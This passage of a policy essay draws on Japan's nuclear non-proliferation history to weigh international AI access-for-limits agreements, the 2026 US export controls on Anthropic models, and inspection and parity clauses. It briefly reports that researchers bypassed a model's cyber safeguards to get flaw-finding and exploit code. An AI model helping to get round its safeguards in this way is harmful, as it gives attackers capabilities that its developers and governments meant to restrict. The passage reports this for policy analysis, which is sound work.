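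But in June 2026 the US government abruptly stopped foreigners from using two models made by the American company Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that both now needed export licences. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that officials acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards.

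The order covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, and made no exception for allies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 in the afternoon and cut off all its customers that night because it could not reliably separate Americans from foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked Washington for an explanation, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026).

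Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies these as American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still discussing with officials which foreign partners could have Mythos. OpenAI also limited the release of its newest model that month after a government review, according to Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*.

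Companies still restrict their strongest models. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2, for which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply. Governments can also lose privileges they thought were settled. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep its early access to American models for safety testing, after reports that the White House had restricted it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

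### Proposals to trade access for limits

No treaty offers countries access to advanced AI in return for limits on what they build. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Britain and Japan have signed, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The US government is not seeking an AI counterpart to the NPT either. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release and avoided licensing. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", but accepted that AI's bad elements needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

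Several researchers have nevertheless proposed such an exchange. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its title from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. It suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

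*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes much stricter limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the scale of AI training and tracked chips to verify compliance. Members would keep their existing useful applications, so the main benefit of joining would be safety from a more dangerous technology. This is closer to the NPT's central bargain than to its promises about civil nuclear power, because most states gained more from their neighbours not having the bomb than from imported reactors.

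*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the whole comparison fails because AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies spread through the economy, and because it has no equivalent of the scarce material that nuclear inspectors count. The objection is partly right. Inspectors can count advanced chips, which come from few factories and fill large buildings, but the number needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that with enough preparation the problems of verifying an AI agreement could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed.

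Neither side of this argument has said much about how a close American ally would behave if Washington proposed an agreement. Japan's experience suggests five possible answers, and events since 2025 allow a rough test of each.

### Allies ask for what their peers have

By the early 1970s, Japan had given up on equality with the nuclear powers but held out for equality with Western Europe. South Korea still asks for the same reprocessing rights as Japan. The European Commission publicly made a similar complaint about the 2025 chip rule, which put Poland and several other EU members in the second tier, below France and Germany. When the Commerce Department withdrew the rule, it acknowledged that downgrading dozens of countries would have damaged American diplomacy.

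The complaints came from countries that could point to a neighbour with better terms. In June 2026 every foreign country lost access on the same terms, but equal treatment did not reassure Japan, which wanted the models back. An ally negotiating over AI would therefore probably want a guaranteed minimum of access as well as parity. Japan settled for parity in Vienna because the IAEA was imposing a burden, which is easier for a country to accept if its competitors bear it too.

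Britain's early access for testing is the closest current parallel to Euratom's position in 1973, because another ally could cite it when seeking equal treatment. But Euratom's privileges were in a published agreement that Japanese negotiators could compare with their own draft clause by clause. Britain's access depends on arrangements with companies and the goodwill of the White House, so another government would find it hard to establish what equal treatment meant.

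### Mixed signals encourage hedging

Nixon's private advice to Satō contradicted the State Department's public policy and gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a reason to wait. In 2026, the US government again sent conflicting signals. The June executive order avoided licensing, but the Commerce Department demanded licences ten days later and dropped the demand eighteen days after that. The government was also divided over Anthropic. Axios notes that the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as too dangerous for the government's own use.

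Allies have looked for other sources of AI. They have not delayed a decision, as Japan did, because there is no agreement for them to join. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced in July that the country would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links this plan to the American restrictions. Tokyo offered its own AI to India, Malaysia and other partners the same month because it feared foreign curbs, according to *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

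The June order did not prompt the allies' larger programmes. South Korea's contest was a year old by then, and Noetra won its tender eighteen days after Lutnick's letter, too soon for a government to have designed a trillion-yen project in response. The order strengthened the case for these programmes, much as Nixon's remarks strengthened an existing reluctance in the LDP.

Japan has also continued to seek co-operation on AI. A draft revision of its AI plan, published in June 2026, called for closer work with foreign governments and developers on risks such as cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Prime Minister Takaichi made a similar appeal in November, as reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). In 1972 Japan opened talks with the IAEA while remaining free not to ratify the treaty, and it could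 likewise prepare for an AI agreement without committing to one.

### Supply conditions bite when alternatives are few

Fear for their fuel supply influenced Japanese companies in 1976 because they had few other places to get uranium enriched. An ally that uses American AI imports several things, and the United States has much more leverage over some than others.

| Import | Effect if supply stops | Other sources |
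|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel in 1975 | Reactors run until they need refuelling, typically after about a year | Few |
| Access to a closed model | Users lose it within hours | Other American models, and weaker allied or Chinese ones |
| Advanced GPUs | Existing machines keep working, but the country cannot expand or replace them | Few of similar quality |
| Open weights already downloaded | None | Many, with the strongest from China |

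The June order showed that closed models are the easiest to cut off, but they are also among the easiest to replace. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within two weeks Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing were offering alternatives to the missing models. Those alternatives may not have matched the originals, though, and users who needed the very best model for finding security flaws had no substitute.

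Chips give Washington more lasting leverage. A government that has just installed 27,500 GPUs could ignore a threat to cut off exports for a year or two, but its models would fall behind if it could not buy the next generation of chips. So the pressure would be greatest on countries that are about to expand, as South Korea is. Japan was in a similar position in 1975, when its planned reactors mattered more than the ones it was running.

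Allies also have some leverage over the supply of chips, which Japan did not have over uranium. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory in Nvidia's GPUs, Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in making advanced chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. These countries could not easily use this leverage against the United States, because their companies would lose their best customers. But the leverage makes the United States less likely to cut off a major ally's chips completely, and it gives the ally something to offer in a negotiation.

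### Vague rights lead to later disputes

Article IV of the NPT recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy without mentioning reprocessing, and Japan was arguing with Washington over its Tokai reprocessing plant within a year of ratifying the treaty. An AI agreement that promised "access to the benefits of AI" would leave even more unsettled. A member might understand it to include the right to train its own large models, hold the weights of American ones, or use a model without safeguards to test its own power grid for weaknesses.

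The dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it is to draw these lines. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company called this routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but the government treated it as a national security threat. Both descriptions are plausible, since fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

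Anthropic pointed out that the industry and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was. It proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Negotiators could use a scale like this to define when a supplier may suspend access. They would still have to decide who does the scoring, because a company would benefit from low scores, while a nervous government would favor high ones.

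Precise terms protected Japan better than the general right did. Carter's officials felt bound by the narrow wording of the 1968 fuel agreement, and the 1988 agreement listed the plants that had advance consent. An equivalent AI agreement would name the data centres and uses approved in advance, set out a procedure for adding others, and list a few grounds for suspension. But precise terms can be harder to agree on. If the NPT's drafters had tried to settle reprocessing in 1968, they might have lost the support of either the countries that wanted it or the ones that feared it.

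### A right to withdraw is riskier with AI

The Japanese Foreign Ministry used the NPT's withdrawal clause to reassure members of the LDP who did not want to rule out nuclear weapons for good. A similar clause would probably help a hesitant government accept limits on AI, especially while nobody knows how much the technology will matter in ten years, but it would also give the other parties to the agreement more to fear.

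Japan would probably need longer to build a bomb than the NPT's three months' notice, so other countries would have some time to react after the notice expired. AI training can be much faster. Suppose that each of Noetra's 27,500 GPUs sustains 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, an assumed figure that allows for the time chips spend waiting for data. Then:

27,500 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second

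At that rate, the machine would pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2025 chip rule, in eight to nine days, and could perform about 10²⁷ in three months. A state that had prepared its data and software could therefore announce its withdrawal, wait out the notice period the treaty required, and finish training a very large model a week and a half later.

A longer notice period would help, but only if the limits and inspections continued until it ended. Suppliers could also penalize withdrawal, as the United States did when it gave Japan's withdrawal from the NPT as an example of grounds for suspending its consent to Japanese reprocessing. They could end access to closed models and refuse to service or replace chips, but they could not take back weights the country had already downloaded. Harsher penalties would also make the withdrawal clause less reassuring to the politicians it was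 meant to persuade.

### A parity clause for AI inspections

An AI agreement with an international inspection agency could adapt the parity clause of Japan's 1977 protocol like this:

> The agency shall inspect a member's AI developers and data centres on terms at least as favourable as those it applies to any other member or group of members with comparable computing capacity, as long as the member's national inspection body is equally independent of the developers and equally effective.

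The words about computing capacity are new. Without them, a country with one enormous data centre could demand inspections as light as those for a country with none. The agency would also need a reference case, which in 1977 was Euratom. No AI inspectorate has a comparable record, so the first national body to win the agency's trust would set the standard for the rest.

A national body would have to prove its independence, which would be difficult in many countries. Japan's trade ministry is paying for Noetra's models and also oversees the agency that houses the Japanese AI Safety Institute. South Korea's science ministry runs the national model contest and oversees the research institute that houses the country's AI safety institute. Inspectors would need their own budget, a legal right to enter data centres and a director whom the ministry promoting the industry could not dismiss. Japan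 faced the same difficulty in 1977 with its state-owned reprocessing plant.

The body would then have to show that it knew where the country's chips were. It could compare customs and sales records with the serial numbers it found in data centres, and check electricity use for signs of large undeclared sites. Noetra's planned capacity of 140 megawatts would be hard to hide, but a few hundred GPUs in an ordinary office building would be much easier.

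The inspectors would have to account for how the chips are used as well as count them. Nuclear inspectors look for "material unaccounted for", and AI inspectors could look for unexplained computing. On the same assumption as before, 27,500 GPUs perform about 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the inspectors could not explain 1 per cent of that, the gap would be 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a little under half of the 10²⁶ threshold. A gap of 2.3 per cent would be enough to hide a training run that reached the threshold. The national body would therefore have to keep its errors below about 2 per cent, and lower still if a developer could spread one training run over several sites or years.

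Finally, the body would have to show that it could test models competently. Just as the IAEA rechecks some of Euratom's samples, an AI agency could rerun some of a national body's tests. If the body ran 200 tests on a new model and got 20 of them wrong, through carelessness or on purpose, an agency that repeated 20 of the 200, chosen at random, would have about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one bad result. Repeating tests would not reveal dangers that the national body had never tested for, so the agency would also need some tests of its own, kept secret from the developers.

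In return, developers could expect fewer foreign inspectors and better protection of their secrets. Governments can already require nuclear inspectors to study sensitive designs on site, and AI developers could likewise let inspectors query a model on the company's machines without copying its weights.

The clause would mean little to companies that compete with American ones unless the United States accepted such visits for its own models. Under the order of June 2026, not even Anthropic's foreign staff could use Fable or Mythos, so a foreign inspector could not have tested either model. In the 1970s, Japan accepted that inspections of the nuclear powers would be voluntary. Allies might accept the same arrangement for AI, but the commercial complaint would return, and nearly all the leading AI companies are in the two countries most likely to claim an exemption.

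Any such clause should also specify who decides whether two national bodies are equally good. The 1977 protocol left this to consultation, with arbitration as a last resort. Arbitration can take years, so an AI model would probably be obsolete by the time arbitrators ruled on its inspection.

### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear supplier can help a country generate electricity without giving it a bomb. Reactor fuel is well below weapons grade, so a customer would have to process it further to make a bomb, in a plant that inspectors can recognise. With AI, the capability a supplier offers may be the one the agreement is meant to limit. Fable and Mythos differed only in their safeguards, and Anthropic itself thinks no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass.

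Suppliers could reduce this problem by running closed models on their own computers and offering access to them, so that they can watch for misuse and stop it. This gives them more control than the United States ever had over fuel in a Japanese reactor. But a country that has just lost its access overnight may see that control as the main reason to build its own model. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) also considers sharing the money made from AI. That would avoid spreading the capability, but it would do little for a government worried about cyberattacks.

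American protection made it tolerable for Japan to give up nuclear weapons, but the United States has not promised any ally continued access to its best AI models or an equal defence against hostile AI. The existing alliance covers part of the danger, since the two governments agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could in some circumstances count as an armed attack under the security treaty. But nuclear deterrence works without anyone firing a missile, whereas a promise of AI access would be useful only if the supplier kept delivering new models. The June order would have broken such a promise three days after Anthropic released its newest models.

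Chinese developers also offer allies a source of advanced AI that had no good equivalent in the nuclear trade of the 1970s. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) reports that by 3 December the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Open-weight models trail the best American models by some months, but anyone can download them, and neither Washington nor Beijing can switch them off afterwards.

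This weakens any American threat to withhold models. It would also weaken an agreement that left China out, because allies would be limiting themselves while their own companies could download Chinese models. Many governments would hesitate to run a power grid or an army on Chinese software, and Tokyo wants to rely less on both the United States and China. But for ordinary business uses, companies may care more about price. France stayed outside the NPT until 1992 and sold nuclear technology throughout, but it came to co-operate with the other suppliers on export rules. Model weights that are already on thousands of computers would be much harder to bring back under control.

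A delay as long as Japan's would also do an ally much more harm in AI, because the technology changes faster. The reactors Japan was planning when it signed the NPT were still useful when it ratified six years later. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, a country that waited six years would see about fifteen new versions before it joined. Any limit based on the size of a training run would need revising several times in the meantime, and an ally holding out for access to a particular model would get it long after it had stopped being useful. Promises about how a country will be treated stay useful longer, so an ally with limited bargaining power might do better to ask for a parity clause than for any specific technology.
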